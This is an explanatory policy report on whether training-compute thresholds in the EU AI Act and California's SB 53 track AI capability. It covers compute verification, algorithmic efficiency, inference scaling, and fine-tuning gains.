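In the EU, a provider that crosses the threshold must give the Commission its compute estimate to two significant figures and explain how it calculated the figure. The Commission can also demand documents, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Most providers of smaller general-purpose models must keep a record of their training compute for inspection. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model is in the systemic-risk class, so a developer that believes its open model is below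 the threshold doesn't have to keep the record that regulators could use to check.

California requires less disclosure. SB 53's transparency report covers matters such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training compute. However, when the California Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions each year, it must aim for ones that people outside the company can verify.

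Erben and colleagues looked at how a regulator could check a developer's declared total. The regulator could compare the design-based and hardware-based estimates, and perhaps a third based on electricity use. A tenfold mismatch would be evidence of a false report. But honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and a dishonest developer could supply false inputs that agree with each other. Cloud companies' records would be harder to fake, but they give only an upper limit on the size of a run, and a developer could split the work among several providers. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need other governments' help or the companies' consent to get the records.

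Finding undeclared runs is even harder. Erben and colleagues suggest making cloud companies identify their largest customers, mapping big computing clusters from public records or satellite images, and protecting whistleblowers, whom EU law already partly covers. A regulator could also look for models that perform suspiciously well for their reported compute, but a developer with unusually efficient methods would look the same as one that lied about its compute.

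Ansari rates billing records as usable now. Software that recognizes AI training from a cluster's activity has reached 95% accuracy, but researchers haven't systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work. Meters built into the chips would give stronger evidence. Ansari cites an estimate that these would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

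### How exact the count needs to be

Erben and colleagues argue that an approximate count is good enough, because thresholds are meant to separate models that differ by factors of ten. For example, mistaking a training run of 2 × 10^25 operations for one of 4 × 10^25 doesn't change its legal status in Europe or California. This is a good argument for most models when compute is used as a first filter, because a regulator that only wants to know which models to examine has little need for a precise count.

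The argument assumes that whatever the count leaves out is small. Epoch AI's published estimates omit synthetic data. Epoch AI also reported in its 2025 essay that compute for reasoning training, a form of post-training that relies heavily on reinforcement learning, was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months. If a growing share of training compute falls outside the count, the error could exceed a factor of two.

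If a compute estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction, any model between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations could be on either side of California's threshold of 10^26. If the compute used in the largest runs doubles every six months, it takes a year to pass through that range, and during that year the status of the newest and least understood models would be in doubt. A developer that wants to avoid the law can also plan a run just below the threshold and settle doubtful items in its own favour. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of the total. A developer with 8.5 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 1.8 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning could use that allowance to report 8.5 × 10^25, when the full total of 1.03 × 10^26 is over the threshold. The Commission at least tells providers whose estimates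 fall below its own threshold to keep monitoring their compute for as long as the model is in use.

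## How better algorithms lower the compute a capability needs

Even an exact compute total becomes a worse guide to a model's ability over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same results from fewer operations. They filter training data more carefully, change the model's design, or better match its size to the amount of training text, as DeepMind did with Chinchilla. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. The term is slightly misleading, since it also covers gains from better data.

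Researchers often combine efficiency with the number of operations in a single measure, effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × gain in efficiency since a reference date

Suppose methods have become four times as efficient since 2024. A developer that trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations today gets roughly the ability that 2 × 10^26 operations would have produced in 2024, so the model's effective compute is 2 × 10^26. The laws count only physical operations, so this model is below California's threshold of 10^26, even though an equally capable model trained with 2024 methods would have been above it.

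### How researchers measure the gain

Researchers can't observe the gain from better algorithms directly, so they estimate it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two ways to do this. Researchers can choose a level of ability and measure how quickly the training compute of models that reached it fell over the years, or they can fit a statistical model to data on compute, release dates and performance. Both methods need compute figures that the leading developers mostly keep secret.

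*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted statistical models to historical data and estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The estimate covers only pre-training, and the data end in 2023. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, who led the study and later wrote the Epoch AI essay, now calls that assumption clearly false and cites a critic's argument that the true rate of progress might be as much as nine times slower.

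A year later, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used scores from 179 models on 38 tests to put all the models on one scale of ability. They related ability to compute with a simple equation:

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain in ability for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute, and b is the quality of the developer's methods. The estimate of k, which averaged 0.168, comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation differ in size but share a training recipe. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. At constant ability, that rise lets the logarithm of compute fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77. The compute needed for a given ability therefore fell about sixfold a year, or by half about every four and a half months.

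That result depends heavily on k. The estimated fall in the compute needed was a factor of 4 a year using one Llama generation and 20 using another, and the full range of uncertainty ran from 1 to 50. Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI essay, with post-training included, is a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. He adds that this guess might change from day to day.

Some estimates are higher still. Scher (2025), in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, measured how fast training compute fell among later models that matched an earlier model's ability. A re-run without some disputed data points gave a median reduction of 16-fold a year and a mean of 44-fold. Scher acknowledges that the data leave out proprietary models whose compute is not public. OpenAI's o1, for example, probably reached the level of xAI's Grok 3 earlier and with less compute.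 Leaving out such a model overstates the compute first needed to reach that level, and therefore how fast it later fell.

The published estimates support one another less than they seem to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an efficiency gain of 2 to 6 times per year, but that range comes from a 2024 study and nearly matches the interval in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, so it probably isn't separate evidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* looks at three estimates with halving times of six to eight months and argues that they measure different things, since two are about the cost of training a model and the third is about the cost of running one.

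### Gains that appear only in large runs

Most of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same share of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade and measuring how much compute each innovation saved. Together, the innovations they tested cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. With generous allowances for innovations they couldn't test, the total was still under 100, compared with a statistical estimate of 22,000 for 2012 to 2023.

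They found a likely explanation when they trained the models at several sizes. Most innovations saved about the same share of compute at every size, but the advantage of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, over its predecessor, the LSTM, grew with larger runs. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to the scale of 2023, the gains reached a factor of 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that came from the switch to Transformers and Chinchilla's rebalancing of model size and data.

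Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the trend a long way, from LSTM runs below 10^17 operations to about 10^22, which is itself a thousandth of the European threshold. Ho and colleagues wanted to check whether efficiency improves faster in larger runs but didn't have enough data. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the idea with invented numbers, in which the mixture-of-experts design cuts compute by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and a factor of 4 at 10^25.

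Better data may explain much of the rest. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and data sets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, the newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they raised efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, far less than the statistical estimates. Patel and Han think their runs were too small to show many of the gains. They also note that careful filtering may matter less for a large model, which has the capacity to learn from mediocre text too.

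If algorithmic gains are larger in larger runs, better methods help a company training at 10^25 operations more than a university group training at 10^20. Past rates of improvement may also be a poor guide to the future. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of ever-larger models can appear to gain 63 percent in efficiency every year when compared with LSTMs, and nothing when compared with ordinary Transformers. Part of the historical trend may come from developers running known methods at greater scale, which wouldn't reduce the compute needed to reproduce today's abilities. If a legislature wrote effective compute into law, the total would likewise depend on which old method it chose for comparison.

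### How long a fixed threshold holds

If the compute needed for an ability halves every T months, it falls to a tenth in about 3.3 × T months (T × log₂(10)). With a halving every eight months, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about 27 months. The table gives the same calculation for the other estimates.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for 10^26 to become 10^25 |
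|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small runs only | 1.57 times | 61 months |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, halving every 14 months | 1.8 times | 47 months |
| The same study, halving every 8 months | 2.8 times | 27 months |
| The same study, halving every 5 months | 5.3 times | 17 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 15 months |
| Epoch AI, including post-training | 10 times | 12 months |
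| Scher, median for catching up | 16 times | 10 months |

SB 53 took effect in January 2026 with the same threshold as President Biden's order of October 2023, 10^26 operations. On the central 2024 estimate, algorithms improved enough in those 27 months that a developer could match the ability of a 10^26-operation model from October 2023 with a tenth of the compute. The least capable model covered by the threshold was therefore considerably stronger in 2026 than in 2023.

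The cost of training a model to a given capability falls faster than the number of operations required, because chips get cheaper too. Heim and Koessler's figure for a final training run of 10^26 operations is $70 million. After 27 months, a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency would cut the cost of an equally capable model to $7 million, and cheaper computation would lower that to a little over $3 million.

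### What Anthropic disclosed

Until December 2026, most arguments about efficiency at the frontier relied on outside estimates. On 4 December, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who also worked on the 2020 scaling-law paper, posted on X that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year used less than 10^26 operations. Some of these models had "pushed the frontier of capabilities", and some were well below that figure. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms and thought outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute. He later clarified that the totals include post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

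This is the best public evidence so far that a model can be at the frontier and below the American threshold, but it is vague. McCandlish didn't publish totals for individual models or identify the ones below 10^26, and "most" could exclude the strongest ones. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same discussion, thinks the statement is consistent with Claude Mythos and Claude Fable having used more than 10^26 and several versions of the smaller Claude Opus having used less. In that case, the threshold would still cover Anthropic's most capable models. Outsiders also can't tell whether any of the low-compute models learned from the outputs of a larger one, whose training compute would not be included in their totals.

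Anthropic had earlier told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, according to a note by Mollick quoted in Willison (2025). At Clark's 2024 prices, that would buy a few times 10^25 operations. Anthropic also said then that future models would be much bigger. Some may well have been, but most of the 2026 models were still below 10^26.

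The disclosure suggests that outside estimates can be badly off. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models started with about 3 × 10^26 operations of pre-training, and lowered the guess after McCandlish's post. The largest training run Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26. *AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) relays a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If that is right, OpenAI used about ten times as much compute for its leading model as Anthropic did for most of its own.

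A run of that size was hard to justify not long ago. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that it would take at least 200,000 chips, at a time when OpenAI had around 500,000 and needed many of them to serve customers. The Times figure and McCandlish's statement can both be true, because the two companies may not be equally efficient. If they are both true, the compute totals would be a poor guide to which company had the stronger model.

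Anthropic has several interests in this debate. The post describes the company as more efficient than its peers, which was useful publicity while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The post also supports Anthropic's policy position that regulators should look at what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of each run. On the same day, Kaplan, another co-founder, published Anthropic's record of pre-training loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan discusses whether companies should use loss to decide when to slow down, and objects that loss doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning.

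Other parts of the disclosure go against Anthropic's interests. McCandlish said that revealing the information hurt Anthropic competitively, and that the lower threshold it has recommended since June would probably affect it more than most developers. A company that wanted to avoid oversight would have had good reason to let people keep thinking its models were above 10^26. However, the claim that Anthropic is more efficient than its rivals is weak because, as McCandlish acknowledged, Anthropic doesn't know their training figures. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) argues that every AI company could publish the compute used for each model right away, which would settle the matter.

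Using OpenAI's own data, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of code had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Larger runs, better data and better algorithms could each have caused this acceleration, so the loss record can't confirm McCandlish's explanation.

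### Which model is first, and how many follow

Defenders of thresholds can reasonably reply that efficiency also helps the developers with the most compute. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown make this argument in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), which distinguishes an access effect, where more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance, from a performance effect, where each developer gets more from the compute it already has.

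Suppose one company trains with 10^26 operations and another with 10^25, and methods then become ten times as efficient. The smaller company can now match the capabilities the larger one had before. But the larger company, using the same number of operations, now has an effective compute of 10^27, still ten times that of the smaller one. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that large investors in compute will tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and that governments can use the time before those capabilities spread to prepare. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that larger runs gain more from new methods, the leader's advantage would grow.

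The argument is about companies with a lot of compute, whereas the laws count the operations used to train a single model. A company's total compute and the compute used for each of its models were once more closely related than they are now. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026 at just under $10 billion. A 10^26-operation training run would cost about 1 percent of that, at Clark's 2024 price of about $100 million including failures. So Anthropic fits the description of a rich developer that reaches new capabilities early, even though most of its models fall below the American threshold. A threshold based on individual models can therefore miss the performance effect even when the effect holds.

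A fixed compute threshold can cover the first model with a dangerous capability but miss later models that have it. Nesov considers the possibility that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. If a dangerous capability first appeared in a model trained with that much compute, a threshold of 10^26 would cover that model. But if the compute needed for the capability halves every eight months, another developer could reproduce it with less than 10^26 after about 13 months. The delay would be about 8 months if the halving time were 5 months, and about 22 months if it were 14. Nesov guesses that new methods in 2026 have already cut the compute needed by a factor of three, which would put a model of Fable 5's ability at the threshold.

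The faster catch-up estimates are more relevant to the second question, because later developers can copy published methods and learn from existing models. Proposals for international agreements often depend on how soon those developers catch up. backslashN worries that some proposals rely on monitoring every cluster large enough to train a dangerous model, and that unmonitored clusters may become sufficient sooner than planned. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need, which nobody has established.

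Epoch AI has noted that if better pre-training algorithms were the only problem, regulators could handle it by updating thresholds from time to time. But the direction of the update depends on what the threshold is for. To pick out the few models most likely to have new capabilities, a regulator would raise the threshold as the largest runs grew, which they do about fivefold a year according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. To keep covering every model with a known dangerous capability, it would have to lower the threshold as methods improved. A cut from 10^26 to 10^25 would offset about 27 months of progress on the central 2024 estimate, and about a year on Ho's more recent guess.

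If the legislature leaves the threshold at 10^26, the number of models that cross it each year will keep growing, and the models below it will keep becoming more capable. Many of the models that cross it will have abilities that regulators have already examined in earlier models. The threshold can still catch the first model with a new dangerous capability, but only if that model's training compute exceeds it.

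## How computing at the time of use raises capability

A finished model can do better work without further training if whoever runs it spends more computation on each task. Researchers call this inference scaling. It became commercially important in September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Epoch AI compared o1 at a high setting with GPT-4o, probably its base model. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48 percent and o1 scored 77 percent. On hard competition mathematics, GPT-4o scored 50 percent and o1 scored 95 percent. The extra training for o1 probably took less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. But the gains came partly from that training and partly from the longer answers, so the comparison doesn't show how much computation at the time of use contributed on its own.

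### Ways to spend more on a task

The simplest way to raise capability with more computing at the time of use is to have the model reason for longer. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A model that writes out its working can therefore build on intermediate results, detect a mistake and try another approach.

Another way is to run the model many times on the same problem and pick the best answer. The choice can come from a majority vote, from a second model that scores the answers, or from a direct test such as running a piece of code. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

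1 − (1 − p)^k

If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time would have a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Real attempts aren't fully independent, because a model tends to repeat its errors. Extra attempts also help only if someone can recognise the right answer. That is often easy in hacking, because the target computer shows whether an attack worked.

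Agents combine these methods. Software around the model lets it run commands, read the results and choose its next step, sometimes hundreds of times. When the history grows too long for the model to process, the model can summarize it and continue from the summary. An agent can also hand parts of the job to other copies of the model, which work in parallel.

### What the extra computation costs

Running a model with N active parameters takes about 2N operations per token, a third of the 6N needed in training. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, apply the lower figure both to the tokens a model reads and to those it writes. For a model trained on D tokens, the number of tokens T at which use has cost as much as training is:

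2NT = 6ND

T = 3D

N cancels out, so a model of any size reaches this point after processing three times as many tokens as its developer trained it on. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it would get there after about 44 trillion, which would take about 15 months for a service that processed 100 billion tokens a day. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* limits the rule to short inputs. For long ones, the estimate of compute per token is too low, because comparing each token with all the earlier ones takes additional compute.

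A single task costs very little by comparison. An agent that used 50 million tokens on a model like DeepSeek-V3 would need roughly:

2 × 37 billion × 50 million ≈ 3.7 × 10^18 FLOP

This is about a millionth of the model's pre-training compute. If a law added it to the training total, the extra compute would almost never push a model over a threshold, even if those 50 million tokens let the model do something dangerous that it would otherwise fail to do.

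Expected use can also change how much compute a developer uses for training. A smaller model takes less compute to run, so a developer that expects heavy demand can save compute overall by training a smaller model on more data. Sardana and colleagues give the example of a developer that wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 10 trillion tokens in use. Training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much data would give the same quality with 28 percent fewer operations across training and use, though training alone would take about 29 percent more. Two equally good models could therefore fall on opposite sides of a training-compute threshold because their developers expected different amounts of use.

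### The same model at different budgets

In an early controlled comparison in 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues gave a small model extra computation on mathematics problems, through repeated attempts and revisions, and compared it with a model about fourteen times larger using the same amount of compute. The small model could outperform the larger one on problems it already solved some of the time, but the larger model did better on the hardest problems. *The Inference Gap*, a conference poster on AI governance by Caparelli Piochi, repeats the fourteenfold result without mentioning that it depended on the difficulty of the problems.

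The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran a broader test. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five sets of difficult tasks. Each model had ten runs at every task, with a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens per run, and could keep submitting new answers. In half of the runs, the model received a score for each answer. The table shows the average gain from raising the token limit above the level usual in published tests.

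| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (tasks at a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
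| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains varied widely between models, and the mathematics sample had only twelve problems. The software results look small partly because the usual budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary of this research, starts from a lower budget and reports that raising it from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software tests by about 25 percent. On the medical test, all six models stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work.

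McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was correct, so their figures hold only if someone can pick out the right one. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model resubmit added 25 points when it was told whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it wasn't. A hacker usually gets such feedback from the target, while someone asking an open-ended scientific question usually doesn't.

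The effect is clearest in cybersecurity. AISI and the security company Irregular gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt on a set of private hacking tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8 percent of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens.

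AISI also estimates a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is less certain because AISI says the longest task in its cyber suite takes 12 hours. Still, the same models look several times more capable at the higher budget, without any change in their training.

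### What this does to a threshold

A model's training compute stays fixed after release unless someone trains the model further, but its performance on a particular task also depends on who runs it and how much computing they use. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million, which could change a risk assessment. Models below a threshold may therefore be more dangerous than their training compute suggests, and a developer that tests a model above the threshold with too few tokens may wrongly conclude that it is safe.

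Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, worked out how far this could undermine the thresholds. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests a rule of thumb in which each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training. If someone runs a model trained with 10^24 operations using 10,000 times the usual inference compute, the rule gives:

24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8

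10^26.8 ≈ 6 × 10^26 FLOP

Ord rounds this up and says the model might perform like one trained with 10^27 operations. The model's actual training compute is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of California's.

The rule is rough because ten times the inference compute can be worth anywhere from 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute, according to *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025; revised version, Centre for the Governance of AI technical report, October 2025). Over four tenfold increases, the result ranges from about 8 × 10^25 to 10^28. Ord also notes that the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases, although developers keep finding ways to extend them.

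Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, checked the exchange rate against public test results. The best models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens to score 70 percent on a science test, and those trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. The paper describes the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times, but the two token counts give a ratio of 14. If the ratio held for each tenfold increase in training compute from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, the smaller model would need about 3,000 times as many tokens at a ratio of 14, or 16,000 times as many at 25, a range that includes Ord's figure of 10,000.

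The data therefore give more support to Ord's exchange rate than to the claim that it holds over such a long range. In every period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens, and models trained with more compute scored higher at any given token budget. The models came from different developers and many of the training compute totals are estimates, so this isn't a controlled experiment. The analysis also leaves out repeated attempts, so it may understate what a determined user could achieve.

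Ord assumed that growth in pre-training would slow or stop, which has so far been wrong. The largest training runs, such as those for Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra, have kept growing, and developers have increased inference compute as well. By October 2025, Ord had already softened an earlier warning that inference scaling might break the whole threshold-based approach. In the revised version, Ord writes that inference scaling complicates thresholds but that regulators needn't abandon them, because the most capable models will probably still be those that use the most compute.

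### What the law asks about inference

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU AI Act, President Biden's revoked order and the UK's voluntary code, and found that none attached a duty to inference. The survey omits the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which also use only training compute to decide which models they cover. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that regulators could cover reasoning models only with quite a stretched reading of the EU Act's phrase about "cumulative compute" used for training. The European Commission's later guidelines partly addressed this by including reinforcement learning in the count.

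Ansari's finding concerns which models a law covers, but a law can still require developers of covered models to consider inference. Ord points out that under the EU's code of practice for the most advanced models, developers should take inference compute into account. A developer in Europe whose model took more than 10^25 operations to train therefore has a legal reason, which developers below the threshold normally lack, to test it with a realistic amount of inference compute.

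### Whether cost limits the danger

Defenders of thresholds can reply that heavy inference is expensive and needs large data centres, which would give governments another point of control. This is a good argument about widespread use, because if every task takes a hundred times as much computation, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply, so most users can't multiply their token use by a thousand.

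The argument is much weaker for a few important tasks. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's hacking attempts cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Some of Irregular's hardest tasks cost close to $100 per attempt. Twenty attempts at AISI's average price would cost about $200, which a criminal group could easily afford.

An attempt like this also doesn't need a large data centre. At the rate Clark assumed for training, one H100 chip could perform 3.7 × 10^18 operations in a little over an hour. Generating text uses chips less efficiently, and a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 needs several chips to hold its parameters, but the job is still tiny compared with a training run. Ord adds that inference is easier than training to spread across many sites, and therefore harder to monitor. Epoch AI reports that much of the world's AI compute is outside the leading labs.

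Companies that sell access to closed models can see how many tokens each customer uses and can cut a customer off. They have no such control when someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on rented chips. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. If that gap holds, a capability that first appears in a closed model could be available in open-weight models, outside the provider's control, within months.

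### Whether the strongest models gain most

Another reply is that inference scaling makes strong models stronger, so regulators should still look first at the largest training runs. The evidence mostly supports the claim about strong models. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved more tasks at large inference budgets, especially hard tasks, and solved them more reliably on most tests. On the mathematics problems, the two oldest models stopped improving earlier than most of the newer ones.

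The best evidence on training compute itself comes from two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on the same day. Training the larger one took about nine times as much compute. In Ruiloba Portilla's comparison, the larger model scored higher at every token budget, and on a scientific programming test it gained about five times as much from each additional token. On another test the smaller model gained more, perhaps because the larger one had less room to improve.

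A strong model can fall below the legal thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that the two gpt-oss models used about 5 × 10^23 and 5 × 10^24 operations, which puts both below even the European threshold. According to Caparelli Piochi, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, used about 3.5 × 10^24 operations and matched the results that OpenAI reported for o1. McFadyen and colleagues compared models by release date, which is a poor substitute for training compute now that Anthropic has said most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 operations.

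Stronger models can also make a large token budget unnecessary. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in its cyber suite with only 2.5 million tokens. A larger budget makes little difference on those tasks, so evaluators need harder ones to measure its effect.

### How long a result stays expensive

The cost of getting a given result from a model is falling quickly. Epoch AI estimates that it drops by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the result. Ruiloba Portilla gets a median factor of 73 a year for the cost of running a broad set of tests, though other ways of averaging the same data give 27 to about 32,000. A hacking attempt that costs $60 today would cost about $7 a year later if the cost fell by a factor of 9, and about 80 cents if it fell by a factor of 73.

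This suggests that heavy inference is a temporary stage before better models do the same work cheaply, so high cost protects the public only for a short time. An expensive test can show regulators what many more people will be able to afford in a year or two. AISI is working on predicting the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones, so that evaluators don't have to pay for the largest budget every time.

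### Proposals to count or monitor inference

Ord considers a second, lower threshold of about 10^24 operations for models whose post-training prepares them to use a lot of inference compute. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b would be above it, and gpt-oss-20b would be below. This threshold would fit the evidence better than 10^26 does, but regulators would have to decide which kinds of post-training count. Ord rejects the simpler idea of adding inference to the existing total, because the current laws are meant to regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". Under that rule, the same model would be above the threshold for one user and below it for another.

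Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget available for each call to a model, test for dangerous capabilities at that budget, and keep records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses. The declaration would work only when a provider controls access. It would also miss much of what agents do, because an agent can make hundreds of calls, each within the declared limit.

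Caputo suggests that governments monitor inference compute. The four large providers in Ansari's survey already count the tokens in each request. Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that providers already sell the underlying technology for fifteen, including usage records and limits on how fast a customer can send requests. But none of the twenty would be adequate against a capable government running its own models, and a user could spread requests across many accounts. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring a training run does.

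Changing the tests would require fewer new arrangements. McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to report results across a range of budgets and compare models at the same budget, so that readers can see whether a score was still rising when the test stopped. At AISI's average of $10 per attempt, five attempts at each of the study's 71 hacking tasks would cost about $3,550 per model, which any company that trains large models can afford.

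## How fine-tuning, distillation and tools change a finished model

Developers can make a finished model much more capable without repeating its pre-training. They can train it briefly on new examples, have it learn from a stronger model, or connect it to software such as a web browser. These changes usually take so little compute that they hardly affect the legal total. To put the improvements on one scale, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, asked how much extra training compute would have produced the same result. They call this the compute-equivalent gain:

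compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

Here C is the compute used to train the original model, and C′ is the compute a similar model would need to reach the improved score without the enhancement. Suppose fine-tuning raises the score of a model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations as much as five times the training compute would. C′ is then 10^25 operations, so on that test the model performs like one at the European threshold, although its own training compute has barely changed.

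| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time compute, as a share of original training | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser (WebGPT) | More than 13 on a question-answering test | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |
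| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science, more than 67 on mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |
| Software that runs a model as an agent (LATS) | More than 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times higher |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | More than 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |

Many of these figures are minimums. Toolformer, for example, has 6.7 billion parameters and beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, so its gain on those tests was more than 20-fold. The InstructGPT results show how much the gain depends on the test. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single figure. They also couldn't tell how the gains change in larger models, or how large the total gain is when a developer combines several enhancements.

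### Training on a stronger model's answers

Fine-tuning takes as many operations per token as pre-training but uses far fewer tokens. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) gives the cost of teaching a model one narrow task, extracting facts from radiology reports. Having a larger model label 2,000 reports cost $4.88. Fine-tuning on them took 1.65 hours on a single chip and cost $1.17.

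Early in 2025, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues showed in *s1* that a small amount of fine-tuning could also improve general problem-solving. They collected 59,000 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning and an answer for each. They then chose 1,000 examples for difficulty, variety and quality, and used them to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips.

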